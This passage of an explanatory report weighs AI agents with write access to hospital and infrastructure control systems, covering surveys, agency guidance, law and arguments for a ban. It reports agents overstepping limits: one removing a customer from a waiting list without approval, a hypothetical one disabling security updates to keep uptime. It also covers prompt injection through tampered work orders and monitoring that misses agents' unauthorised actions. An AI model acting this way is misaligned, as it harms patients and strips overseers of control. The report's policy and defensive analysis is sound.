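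The tests would reveal more than a questionnaire sent to the vendor, whose staff may not know how a particular hospital's contractors set up the product.

### Deployments with a published design

Google has published enough detail to trace a command from its data centre cooling AI to the equipment. The AI had write access through a two-way cloud connection, the same basic arrangement that SANS found in most AI systems with write access. Google relied on the data centre's own check of each command, and on operators who could take over, rather than on isolating the AI.

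The design looks sound, but the description comes from the company that built it. Google reported energy savings and explained its safeguards, but did not report a test in which someone took over the cloud service and tried to send harmful commands. The later experiment with Trane at two commercial sites has the same limitation, since it measured how well the AI kept within its limits in normal operation. That is good evidence about the AI's mistakes, but only weak evidence about how the system would handle an attack.

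The newer controller for chilled-water valves is easier to isolate because it makes its decisions on a device inside the building. In principle, an owner could run it with no outside connection. Whether an owner does so depends on the building's wiring and how the installer expects to deliver updates.

Security vendors make stronger claims. Tom Sego, who runs BlastWave, a sponsor of Takepoint's survey, says his company hides control systems so thoroughly that attackers have "no path to reach them". The press release quoting him cites no outside test of this. There is reason to ask for one, because Anthropic, which has more expertise in AI agents than almost any waterworks or hospital, did not notice for months that its own security tests could reach the internet.

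CISA's intrusion tests at two American infrastructure organisations are closer to what an owner needs, because the testers had no product to sell and tried to break in. But they weren't testing AI, and two organisations are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### How the samples may mislead

People who use AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it, and this alone can make AI use look more common than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 plants use AI in their controls, and 30 percent of them respond but only 15 percent of the others do. A third of the plants that respond would then be AI users, compared with the true share of 20 percent.

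Respondents with AI: 200 × 0.30 = 60

Respondents without AI: 800 × 0.15 = 120

If plants with AI were twice as likely to answer a survey as plants without it, the survey would report that 33 percent of plants have AI when the true share is 20 percent. More respondents wouldn't correct the error, because the difference in response rates would remain.

The answers about write access may err in the other direction. A manager who bought an "advisory" tool will tend to report that it can't send commands, and few managers have tested the claim. In SANS's main survey, only 14 percent of the security leaders reported routine technical checks such as searching the control network for intruders, according to Help Net Security, though SANS cautions that this group was small. Robert M. Lee says that many organisations can't work out after an incident what happened in their control systems or why. At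 such a plant, a harmful command from an AI could be mistaken for an equipment fault.

None of the figures in this section come from a register of AI systems with write access or from inspectors who tested one. A modest inspection programme could produce better estimates than the surveys. If inspectors tried the harmless setpoint change at 300 randomly chosen plants and the AI's account could write at 30 of them, the estimate would be 10 percent, with a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points.

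## What do official guidance and law require?

Since December 2025, security agencies have published three sets of voluntary advice relevant to AI agents in control systems. The binding rules are mostly older, and few mention AI. They regulate who or what can access a system and how its owner approves changes. An owner can therefore ignore the advice, and can let an agent open a valve, without breaking the law.

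### The December 2025 principles

The most specific guidance came on 3 December 2025 from CISA and eight partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise infrastructure owners to understand AI's risks, decide whether they need it, set up rules and tests for it, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

The agencies advise owners to ask, before buying anything, whether established technology would do the job. In their fictional generator example, the owner sets advance targets of 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and false alarms rare enough that operators don't tire of them. The US National Security Agency, one of the nine agencies, summarizes this advice as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

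The agencies' strictest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. By safety they mean physical safety. That clearly covers shutting down a boiler when its pressure rises. It less clearly covers choosing next week's chilled-water temperature to save electricity, though the wrong temperature could endanger patients. An owner who wants to connect an agent could describe most of its work as optimisation, and so outside the warning. A stricter reading, which counts any command that could make equipment dangerous as a safety decision, seems closer to the purpose of the advice.

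For other uses, the agencies prefer giving the AI exported data rather than standing access. They also want limits on active control without a human in the loop, and a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set a threshold at which the fallback takes over. For example, if an AI sets ward temperatures, the old fixed schedule might take over whenever two rooms drift more than three degrees from their setpoints.

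None of this bans AI agents from control systems. The agencies even give advice on AI that actively updates control logic, the program a controller runs, and suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person has to step in. This is surprisingly permissive, because an AI that can rewrite the program may be able to remove a limit written into it.

The advice on contracts would help the hospital whose "advisory" chiller service could change the water temperature. The agencies want vendors to disclose which AI features a product contains, where the models run, and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. They also want customers to be able to switch AI features off. They say a vendor that discovers its AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action should tell its customers, much as it would report a security flaw.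 Logs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines, according to the agencies.

The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements, so these steps are voluntary. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks contributed to it, along with unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. Apart from BP, the named companies all sell security or networking products. They know the field well but have little commercial reason to advise a plant not to connect at all.

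The agencies consider current international AI standards broadly suited to IT, and they warn that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that OT requires. They also consider it an open question whether tools for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for a plant. An owner therefore can't simply ask for a certified AI controller and leave the judgement to the certifier.

### Later advice on agents and access

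The next joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is stricter about which tasks an agent should do. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and not to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Six agencies from five of the seven countries published it on 1 May 2026. Germany and the Netherlands did not take part.

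Taken literally, this advice would rule out an agent that edits medication lists, and probably Epic's tool for filing X-ray findings, since a patient's chart is sensitive information. The agencies acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, so practice already goes beyond their advice. They also describe how to approve an agent's high-stakes actions, which would seem unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. One explanation is that a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk action. In one of their examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a reboot.

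A real case followed in August. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A hospital's scheduling agent could do the same to a patient waiting for a scan.

Under the May guidance, the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions or write to the logs that record its work, and it should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, though an owner shouldn't rely on that check alone.

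The May guidance covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December principles for OT governance. A hospital would therefore use the May guidance for an agent in its electronic health record and the December principles for one that runs the ventilation. It would need both for an agent that reads contractors' emails and also changes setpoints.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which five US agencies and departments published on 29 April, covers how to grant access to a control system. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, even from someone already inside the network, and its owner plans as if an intruder had got in. The guide applies to people and software generally, but several of its recommendations would restrict an AI agent considerably.

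- The owner can set read and write permission for each value in a controller. An agent might read 40 temperatures and write one setpoint.
- The office and the plant should have separate login systems, so that an agent's stolen office login doesn't open the controls.
- Privileged access should last only as long as the work requires, where this doesn't compromise safety.
- Safety systems should sit in a separate zone from the ordinary controls.
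- Anyone with privileged remote access should have to confirm their identity in a second way.

An owner who strictly followed the last of these recommendations would have trouble giving an unattended agent permanent write access through the cloud, the usual route in the SANS survey.

CISA and the other departments also recommend a formal review before any change to a control system or its access policy. Engineers check that the change will work, safety staff check what it might endanger, and operators and maintenance staff assess its effect on their work. Staff make a full backup before and after the change. Giving an agent write access would clearly count as such a change. If a vendor replaced the agent's underlying model, that would arguably count too.

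Old equipment limits how much of this an owner can do, since most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. The departments suggest placing controls around such equipment, such as routing all remote users through one hardened computer. They wrote mainly for federal bodies but encourage other owners to use the guide. WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026) passed it on to water utilities as recommendations.

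Voluntary advice may still matter after an accident, because a court or an insurer might ask why a hospital disregarded it. The law firm Crowell, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), tells organisations to expect growing compliance demands and to keep records of how they reduced the risks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends making one executive responsible for dealing with both the organisation's own use of AI and attackers' use of it. At a plant where IT staff manage the AI's account and engineers manage the controllers, that executive would at least have to know what the account can do.

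### Binding rules and write access

The table sets out whether the main binding rules would stop an operator from giving an AI agent write access today.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Would they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear safety and cybersecurity rules | Nuclear power plants | Almost certainly for safety systems, but not for ordinary office systems |
| NERC reliability standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | No, but they make it slow, and difficult for a cloud service |
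| HIPAA Security Rule | US health care providers, insurers and their contractors | No |
| FDA device cybersecurity duties | Device manufacturers | They can stop a manufacturer, but not directly a hospital |
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Suppliers and users of certain AI systems | No, and the duties start only on 2 December 2027 |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closest to prohibiting AI agents on control systems. Its design criteria require the system that shuts down a reactor to be separate enough from the ordinary controls to keep working when they fail. The NRC also requires nuclear plants to protect their digital safety, security and emergency response systems from cyberattack. Its Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes an acceptable design in which data can only flow outwards from the two most protected levels of the network, so an agent on an outside server can't send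 a command to a safety system. A plant may propose another design, but its approved security plan becomes a condition of its licence.

A plant might instead install the agent inside the protected network. It would have to assess the change, and would need the NRC's permission if the change could cause a malfunction whose result the safety analysis doesn't cover. Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might do, so it is hard to see how a plant could show that it didn't need permission. These rules may change, because in May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations thoroughly and issue the final versions by November 2026.

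The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and federal regulators make them mandatory in the United States. Its cybersecurity standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could disturb the grid within 15 minutes, so they would probably cover an agent that can open a circuit breaker. Utilities rank their systems by possible impact and must place the more important ones behind a controlled boundary, allow only necessary traffic, and authorise and document software changes. People who log in to these systems remotely must go through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication.

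A utility that does all this may give an AI agent write access. Complying is harder with a cloud service, because the utility has to show auditors where the boundary runs and who can physically reach the computers inside it. NERC also requires certified people in the jobs that run the grid in real time. An AI can't hold the certificate, but certified operators have long used automation to adjust generator output, so the requirement doesn't exclude an agent that works under them.

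NERC's standards are lighter for low-impact systems and generally don't apply to local distribution. State regulators usually oversee the lines from a substation to a hospital, so an agent that switched off those lines could black out the hospital without breaching a NERC standard.

**Health records.** The Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects electronic health information. A hospital must restrict access to the people and "software programs" to which it has granted rights, so it can give software access and decide how much. It must also analyse the risks, record activity in its systems, and sign a contract with any vendor that handles patient data on its behalf. The rule allows a hospital to let an agent alter every medication list if the hospital has assessed the risk and can defend its safeguards.

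Hospitals also have some latitude over those safeguards. *The hospital cyber crackdown explained*, from Becker's Hospital Review, notes that the rule labels some protections "addressable", which lets an organisation assess whether they are reasonable in its case. In January 2025 the US health department proposed making all of the protections mandatory.

Its proposal would also require lists of technology assets, network maps, multi-factor authentication, vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year. Contractors would have to confirm in writing each year that they have certain safeguards in place. These duties would help a hospital find out what its AI is connected to, but they would not forbid giving the AI write access.

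The health department (HHS) has postponed its revision of the HIPAA Security Rule. It had planned to act by May 2026 but now classes the proposal as a long-term action, according to Higgins and Hafkey's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Troutman (2026) describes widespread criticism of the proposal, which the Trump administration inherited two weeks after publication. The existing rule remains in effect until the department finishes (HHS, *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*).

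Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers that seek authorisation for a new internet-capable medical device to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. They must also list the device's software components and show that they have processes to keep it secure. Before selling an infusion pump whose dose a language model could change, a company would normally have to convince the FDA that the function was safe and effective.

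A hospital that connects its own agent to a pump already on the ward isn't applying to the FDA for anything. If the hospital modified the pump heavily, the FDA might treat it or its contractor as a manufacturer, depending on the case. In some hospitals, the electronic health record can send the ordered dose to the pump, where a nurse confirms it before the infusion starts. An agent with permission to place orders could therefore also reach the pump indirectly, through a connection the manufacturer designed, with the nurse as the main remaining check.

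The AI that drafts the order may not count as a medical device either. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption seems reasonable while a doctor reads each draft, but it fits poorly if the hospital later lets the software place orders itself.

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in other critical infrastructure. Suppliers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, design the AI so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. Operators will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the AI, and keep its logs. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027.

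An operator may still give a high-risk AI write access if the supplier and operator meet these conditions. The high-risk category is also narrower than the Act's definition of a safety component suggests. That definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which would seem to cover an agent that controls water pressure. But the Act's explanatory recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and aren't necessary for it to function. A supplier could argue that an agent which runs the pumps every day is part of normal operation and so falls outside the category. Owners could make a similar argument under the December principles by calling an agent's work optimisation.

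A system already in service when the duties begin will generally come under them only if its design later changes significantly. An operator could therefore install an agent in 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties for some time, although replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change. In the meantime, many European utilities and hospitals have general cybersecurity duties under the NIS2 directive, such as controlling access and managing risks from suppliers. The directive doesn't forbid giving AI write access, and it doesn't cover most small organisations.

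### Small water systems and hospital ventilation

Small American water systems have some of the weakest controls and the fewest federal duties. Congress requires a community water system that serves more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to its automated systems, write an emergency plan, and certify every five years that it has done both. A utility whose AI can open valves can meet these requirements by recording that fact and describing how staff will respond if the AI opens the wrong valve.

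Most of the country's community water systems are below the threshold. Braham, the Minnesota city whose water plant went offline in the July attack, has fewer than 2,000 residents. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the instruction in court, and the EPA withdrew it that October. Some states have their own rules, but no general federal rule would stop a small town from giving an AI agent its only operator login.

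Hospital building controls fall outside the other rules. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) concerns patient data, which a ventilation controller normally doesn't hold. Ordinary ventilation isn't a medical device, so the FDA's requirements don't apply. The grid rules don't apply either, because a hospital isn't part of the high-voltage grid. In Europe, the high-risk category covers the supply of heat and water, which probably doesn't include the air in a single building.

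To receive Medicare payments, American hospitals must follow building and safety codes that cover ventilation, including the direction of airflow in isolation rooms. These codes hold the hospital responsible for the result, regardless of who or what controls the fans. But an inspector who finds the right pressure during a visit can't tell from that reading whether an AI could later reverse it.

The voluntary December principles and April guide both count building controls as operational technology (OT), so a hospital that wants to connect an AI to its ventilation has fairly detailed advice to follow. It doesn't have to tell any federal regulator about the connection or show that it followed the advice. The EU will require suppliers to register high-risk infrastructure AI with national authorities, but a list of products won't show which operators have given an AI write access to their controls.

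## What are the arguments for and against a complete ban?

Most owners of hospitals and critical infrastructure can legally give an AI agent write access to their control systems, so anyone who wants to keep agents off those systems has to persuade the owners or change the law.

1. No known method makes a language-model agent reliably immune to error and deception.
2. Some failures of a control system can't be undone.
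3. Owners can get most of AI's benefit from systems that only advise.
4. Therefore no agent should have write access to a control system.

Vaughan's rule against AI inside critical systems comes close to this conclusion, while CISA and its partner agencies stop short of it. The premises don't quite prove it, because someone could accept all of them and still think a small chance of harm worth a moderate saving. The argument also needs a comparison of the two. A ban is worthwhile if

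yearly chance of a serious failure × cost of the failure > yearly gain from direct control over advice

Suppose letting an AI run a hospital's chillers would save £20,000 a year more than letting it only advise, and a serious failure would cost £5 million. A ban would then be worthwhile if the chance of such a failure exceeded 0.4 percent a year, or one failure in 250 years. Where patients could die, many people would set the cost of a failure far higher or refuse to put a price on it.

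### Building safely around an agent that can be fooled

Few people who test agents claim that any of them is immune to attack. In the attack tests on simulated offices and banks, the most effective defence also reduced most agents' usefulness more than any other defence did. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and logins may miss a prompt injection or an agent's unauthorised action. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that disconnecting one computer may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can act through several tools and services.

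The usual objection to a complete ban is that engineers have long built safe plants from unreliable parts. Valves stick, sensors drift and operators misread screens, but all are still used because engineers add safeguards such as a second sensor or a relief valve. By this reasoning, engineers could also put limits around an agent.

But a second part helps most when it fails independently of the original. If two sensors are each wrong one day in 100, for unrelated reasons, both are wrong on only one day in 10,000. If two copies of the same model read a work order that an attacker has tampered with, both will probably be fooled, so the second copy adds little. A worn valve also fails more or less at random, whereas an attacker can keep rewording the text until it works.

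The objection therefore succeeds only where the protection is outside the model. For example, a hospital can tolerate an agent that is occasionally fooled while controlling an isolation room only if the room has its own pressure switch. Agents' unreliability is a good reason to require such protection, but it doesn't by itself justify a ban where the protection exists.

### How much of the damage is permanent?

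*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) argues that safety-critical failures are rare in building automation because buildings warm and cool slowly, and interlocks and regulations add protection. Deliberate physical harm is also uncommon. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals typically have little interest in it because hurting people is bad for business (*OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*).

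That argument is convincing for an office, but the slow change of temperature doesn't protect an isolation room, which can lose its pressure difference within minutes. The slow change also didn't save the three compressors at the Israeli food plant. Interlocks help only if the agent can't change them, and criminals' motives are irrelevant when an agent makes a mistake.

The danger of permanent damage supports a ban for only some equipment. A ban seems justified for chlorine dosing, high-pressure mains and the fans of an isolation room, but not for lobby lights and lawn sprinklers. A supporter of a complete ban can answer that equipment is hard to sort this way. For example, one chilled-water system may serve both the offices and the operating theatres, and an engineer who thinks only of the offices may allow a temperature that is wrong for surgery.

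A complete ban is also easier to enforce than a partial one. An inspector only has to check whether any AI account can write to the controls. Under a partial ban, the inspector has to judge whether each exception is safe, and busy owners will keep asking for more exceptions.

### What direct control adds to advice

The measured benefits come mostly from numerical controllers, which learn from sensor readings and don't process text. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes one that ran in a real building for a two-month cooling season. It held indoor temperatures 68 percent better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy, though it didn't lower bills. Such trials are uncommon. The same review cites an earlier one by Wang and Hong, in which only 11 percent of studies of this kind of controller had tested it in a real building.

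Many field trials also overestimate their savings, as Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) explain in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. Researchers often control a few rooms and report the savings for those rooms alone. If the AI lets a room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heating uses more energy. Khabbazi and Kircher simulated this for five cold days in a building where the advanced controller managed the heating in a quarter of the floor area.

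Saved in the controlled quarter: $10.17 − $8.34 = $1.83, or 18 percent

Extra cost in the rest: $31.70 − $30.49 = $1.21

Saved in the whole building: $1.83 − $1.21 = $0.62, or 1.5 percent of $40.66

Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, only 34 covered trials that controlled the whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms. Ignoring that heat causes less error when the controlled rooms have more outside wall, so it doesn't cancel every reported saving. The two trials with Trane are still among the better evidence because the researchers alternated the controllers daily.

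Language models have much less of a track record. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026. It judged none of the systems ready for industry to adopt now, three close to ready, and 63 suitable only for research. Four studies reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use.

One of the systems, a language model in a real office, did have something like write access. It received sensor readings, heat maps and feedback from the occupants, and issued setpoints, with a reported saving of 47.9 percent. This large figure comes from a single trial, and if the model controlled only part of the building, heat from neighbouring rooms could account for some of the saving. A simulated hospital case in the same review showed a saving of 1.9 percent.

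Neubauer and colleagues conclude that language models are most useful for organising information and that conventional methods are better for fast control. In one study they cite, four cooperating agents cut the time an expert needs to produce a building energy model from four hours to nine minutes. The agents did not control any equipment. The conclusion may soon be outdated, since studies published by March had to use older models. Field results for pumping stations and grid equipment are even harder to find, so a waterworks has little evidence to guide its decision.

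Very few studies compare AI advice with direct AI control in the same building. Google's operators asked for direct control because carrying out the AI's advice took too much work. How much an owner loses by settling for advice depends on how often the settings need to change. Suppose a hospital spends £500,000 a year on cooling and direct control would save 10 percent, or £50,000. If an engineer entering two recommended changes a day captured 60 percent of that saving, the hospital would miss out on £20,000 a year by relying on advice.

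Direct control: £500,000 × 0.10 = £50,000

Advice: £50,000 × 0.60 = £30,000

The difference is the £20,000 in the earlier example. All these inputs are invented, and nobody has properly measured the most important one, the 60 percent. The claim that advice brings most of the benefit looks sound at present for language-model agents, because there is so little measured benefit from letting them write to control systems. The claim is weaker for numerical controllers that adjust equipment every few minutes.

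### Utilities with too few staff

A small waterworks may have nobody free to act on an agent's advice. If one operator looks after a town's pumps, a recommendation made at night helps only if it wakes her, but an agent with write access could cover the night shift. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 68 percent of respondents to SANS's main 2026 survey said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. The figure isn't specific to small utilities, but they have fewer people to lose.

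Much of the night's work doesn't need a language model, though. A float switch can stop a pump, and an ordinary controller can start the spare one. When a veteran worker retires, the loss is mostly knowledge, such as which valve sticks in cold weather. An assistant that searches manuals and old work orders could preserve some of it, and Neubauer and colleagues list such support among the uses that deserve trials soon.

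A utility that replaces its operator with an agent has to plan for losing the agent, because it would then have neither. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert M. Lee expects a market correction at some point and asks what happens to a plant if its AI application disappears overnight. Staff shortages are therefore a better argument for conventional automation and searchable records than for giving agents write access, except perhaps where nobody would otherwise watch the plant.

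### Defence at machine speed

Some security specialists think plants need AI that can act, because an attacker's AI works faster than people can respond. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. Martin Riley of the security firm Bridewell says organisations that don't use AI to speed up detection and response are falling behind attackers. In Bridewell's survey of 600 security professionals, 36 percent used AI to automate incident response, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*. The sample included banks and government departments, where a mistaken response doesn't stop physical equipment.

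AI might also protect equipment too rare for anyone to design a security product around. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that there might be only 12 of a given system in the world, and that a city might depend on them. He thinks AI agents make it affordable to tailor defences to those 12. GuidePoint and Bridewell both sell security services, but the laboratory attack in Chantilly took 16 minutes, which makes their argument about speed plausible.

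A defence with the power to block commands can itself shut down the plant. It may mistake an unusual but legitimate command for an attack, or an intruder could trigger it deliberately by sending traffic that looks like an attack. Nozomi Networks, which sells AI for this purpose, accepts in *How CISOs Should Rethink OT/IoT Cybersecurity Priorities* that the usual IT advice to scan, patch and automate more doesn't "translate cleanly" to OT. In the SANS survey on AI threats, respondents said the biggest limits on using AI for defence were doubts about whether they could trust it and a lack of skills (Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026)).

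The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defence is allowed to do. If it raises one false alarm a month and responds by cutting suppliers' remote access for an hour, the waterworks loses 12 hours of remote support a year. If it instead stops the treatment plant, and a restart takes six hours, the town loses 72 hours of water treatment a year.

An automated defence could control suppliers' connections and office logins but not pumps, valves or the link between the control centre and its stations. It could then respond in seconds where most intruders enter, while the controllers kept running. A person would still have to decide how to respond to an intruder already inside the control network, and the slower response there is probably worth accepting. A ban on AI write access to equipment would allow this arrangement, as long as the ban didn't count firewalls as equipment.

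### What would the ban cover?

The wording of a ban matters a great deal, because "AI" and "agent" each cover both too much and too little.

| Wording | What it would remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| No AI on control systems | Agents, but also predictive models that plants have used for years | Staff who put questions to a public chatbot |
| No AI agents | Language-model agents, if the definition is clear | Misleading advice, and numerical models with write access |
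| No write access for language models | Agents that send commands | Misleading advice, and AI-written settings that an engineer loads |

A ban on AI control would still leave operators exposed to misleading AI advice. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a small control-room experiment in which some operators had an AI's recommendations during a simulated plant emergency and others didn't. Those with the AI paid more attention to its suggestions than to the written procedure, yet the two groups recovered the plant about equally well. If the AI had been wrong, its users would have been paying less attention to the document most likely to correct them.

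Hospitals have some experience of bad advice from AI. ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 31 percent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care, and 35 percent weren't sure whether errors had occurred. The tools they encountered most often were scribes that draft clinicians' notes, which a ban on write access to control systems wouldn't affect. ECRI has asked hospitals to report such errors and near misses so that it can investigate them. Because the survey covers clinical AI, it doesn't measure how often AI gives bad advice about ventilation.

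Engineering software is another gap in a ban. Roy Kok of Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions told Food Engineering that the company is adding an AI assistant that creates symbols for operators' screens, including their alarm levels and colour changes. The assistant could cause trouble without sending any commands to the plant. If it sets an alarm level too high and nobody checks, the operator may not learn that a tank is full until it overflows.

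A ban might also lead employees to use AI in secret. Some already try public chatbots on control-system problems without permission, according to Food Engineering, and 20 percent of respondents in IBM's 2025 study reported a breach involving unauthorised AI. An engineer who types a question into his own phone leaves no record at the plant, so an owner who bans AI would do well to provide an approved assistant that can't write to any system.

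### Proposals short of a ban

Scott Reynolds, past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), sees little risk from embedded AI in a segmented network because he thinks the ISA/IEC 62443 series of standards is enough for owners who follow it. But the standards leave the owner to decide whether a permitted connection should carry an AI's commands, and zones don't protect equipment from a model in the same zone.

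Many owners also can't follow the standards in full. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said that some old systems can't be replaced, or even isolated, without serious operational problems. He called the usual recommendations great advice that the industry needed 15 or 20 years ago.

Simonovich assumes that some protections will fail and wants several layers of them, including network segmentation, least privilege, penetration tests and saved copies of known-safe settings. He also wants owners to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. He admits that almost nobody has the money to upgrade everything at once, and he warns that infrastructure will face more capable agents than today's. This makes his layers more urgent, but it also supports a ban, because limits that contain this year's agents may not contain later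 ones.

The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an American industry group, wants AI used to defend control systems. Its November 2026 report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The report's 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic security, AI-enabled defence, and the ability to keep working during a disruption. The Coalition also supports some binding rules. In October it asked CISA to set mandatory security standards for the control systems of federal agencies, whose more than 8,000 buildings include hospitals (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*).

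Lee wants owners to monitor their control networks before they add AI, and to test it as rigorously as they have always tested control systems. His company, Dragos, found that organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Well-monitored plants are probably better run in other ways too, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

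None of these proposals includes a ban, perhaps partly because of commercial interests. Dragos sells monitoring, Siemens Energy supplies power plants, ISA publishes the standards that Reynolds recommends, and security and automation vendors founded the Coalition. A plant with no AI and few connections would need less from most of them. That is a reason to look for evidence behind their claims, though Strand's commercial interest doesn't make his point about old equipment any less true.

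### A perfect operator or the present one?

One argument against a complete ban is that agents should be compared with the operators plants actually have, who usually get tired and miss some alarms. In SANS's main survey, 34 percent of organisations had a cyber incident in their control systems in the past year, and 72 percent of those incidents caused downtime. The share of respondents who said an incident had affected safety rose from 8 to 13 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine. As far as anyone knows, existing staff and ordinary automation were running the systems during nearly all of these incidents.

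An agent should be compared with what the owner has now or could buy for the same money. If a tired operator sends three harmful commands a year and an agent would send one, keeping the agent out leaves the plant worse off. But the agent's one mistake may do more harm, because a fault in a vendor's model can send the same wrong setpoint to 40 hospitals on the same night, while an operator's error affects one plant.

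To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many harmful commands operators, conventional automation and AI each issue per plant per year at similar plants, and how severe each command was. Data on near misses would help because they are more common than accidents. Lee expects AI to make incidents harder to reconstruct, so plants would first need better records. To measure the benefits, a trial could alternate weeks in which AI only gives advice with weeks in which it has direct control of the same building.

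Rare disasters would take far longer to measure. If a group of plants runs for *n* plant-years without a serious failure, the highest yearly chance of failure still consistent with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the chance is below the 0.4 percent in the chiller example, the plants would need

3 ÷ 0.004 = 750 plant-years

That is 250 hospitals for three years without one serious failure. A vendor may replace the model several times in that period, and each replacement makes the earlier record a less reliable guide to how the new model will perform.
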